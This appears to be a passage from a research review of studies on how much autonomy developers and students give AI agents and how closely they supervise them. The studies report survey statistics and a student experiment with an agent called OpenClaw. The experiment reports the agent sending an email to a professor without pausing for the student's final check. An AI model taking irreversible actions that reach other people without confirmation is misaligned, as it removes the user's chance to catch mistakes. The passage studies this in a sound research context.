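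All the predictors together, including risk tolerance, experience and the kind of work, explained only 7% of the variation in how much autonomy developers would accept. Other consistent differences between developers explained a further 42%.

Wu and colleagues asked 203 developers how much autonomy they already grant AI in 11 activities, such as testing and planning. The developers rated each activity from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work). Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in ratings, and differences between activities explained 2.1%. The remaining 70.3% includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities.

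Ratings therefore differed much more between developers than between activities, but each developer's ratings weren't very consistent across activities. The published shares imply a correlation of only about .28 between the same developer's ratings of two activities. Someone who lets an agent write tests independently may still supervise its planning closely. Some of the consistency may also come from survey habits, since some people tend to choose high numbers on any scale.

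The kind of work mattered more in the Microsoft survey. Developers accepted much less autonomy for design and for work such as mentoring and communication than for coding. The difference may partly be because people can object in principle to an AI mentor without having had to decide how closely to supervise one. Wu and colleagues suggest that habit and convenience may have more influence on how much autonomy developers actually grant.

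Self-reported autonomy depends on the tool, the employer and the work as well as on attitude, so it isn't a measure of attitude. One respondent complained that the agent added more work than it saved, but said of their workplace that "we are very pressured to use it". A developer under that pressure might give the agent a lot of autonomy while trusting it very little. The questions were also written for this survey and aren't a validated psychological scale.

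The rating also doesn't measure how often someone interrupts an agent. Two developers could both choose 5 for coding, even if one watches the agent and stops it several times a day and the other reads only the finished code. A third might choose 1 and never interrupt, because they refuse unwanted actions at the approval prompt. Anthropic's experienced users auto-approve more and also interrupt more, which shows that people can give an agent more freedom while intervening more often.

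### Awareness of risk

In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew about the dangers of agents tended to check agents' actions less closely. Of those who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none.

The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how they had recruited developers and for how often and how long the developers had used agents (odds ratio 2.76, 95% interval 1.32 to 5.78). Adjusting for use matters because people who use agents heavily may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. Starting from 43%, the interval corresponds to about 50% to 82%, so the direction of the difference is much clearer than its size. Developers working on systems where failures could cause physical, medical or operational harm also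 reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

Respondents who tick many boxes would appear both more aware and more careless, so the survey does not show that awareness makes people careless. Approving a familiar, harmless command without studying it can also be sensible. Wu and colleagues suggest that some developers may pay less attention to approval requests because they monitor the agent's output instead, and these developers could be quick to interrupt. The survey did not measure when they intervened or whether their approvals were mistakes.

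Carefulness may not be a single trait. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. This difference could easily be due to chance. A questionnaire about general caution might therefore predict how people review code but not how they respond to a running agent.

### Students new to delegation

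How much control people want can also change from task to task. Pochampally and colleagues gave 20 computer science undergraduates five tasks to complete with OpenClaw, an agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but most had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated OpenClaw from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first (standard deviation) |
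|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 (1.27) |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 (0.81) |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 (1.47) |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 (1.39) |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 (1.39) |

Every student mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking. One student had told it to send the message but still expected it to pause for a final check.

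The tasks differed more in how much the students wanted to be asked (Kendall's W = .44) than in how much they trusted the agent (W = .20). W would be 1 if all the students had ranked the tasks identically and 0 if their rankings had nothing in common. Pochampally and colleagues think the students reacted to the email as they did mainly because it reached another person and couldn't be recalled. Checking the assignment was meant to have higher stakes, but the students could verify the agent's answer before submitting anything.

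Trust may also have fallen partly because the email was poor. Students gave it the lowest success rating of the five tasks. They also gave their ratings after the agent had surprised them, and might have reported more trust if they had seen and approved a preview.

The study collected ratings and comments but didn't record interruptions, so it can't show whether students who wanted more control would have stopped the agent sooner. It also included no experienced users for comparison. A strong wish to approve an email may have little to do with being a novice, since experienced developers in Wu and colleagues' survey also wanted agents to check in before sensitive changes.

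Students' ratings differed widely on whether the agent should ask before routine work, but nearly all students wanted it to ask before sending the email. Part of that agreement arises because ratings couldn't go above 5. Still, the ratings suggest that a questionnaire about how much people want control may predict interruptions better when the agent is searching files than when it is about to do something irreversible.
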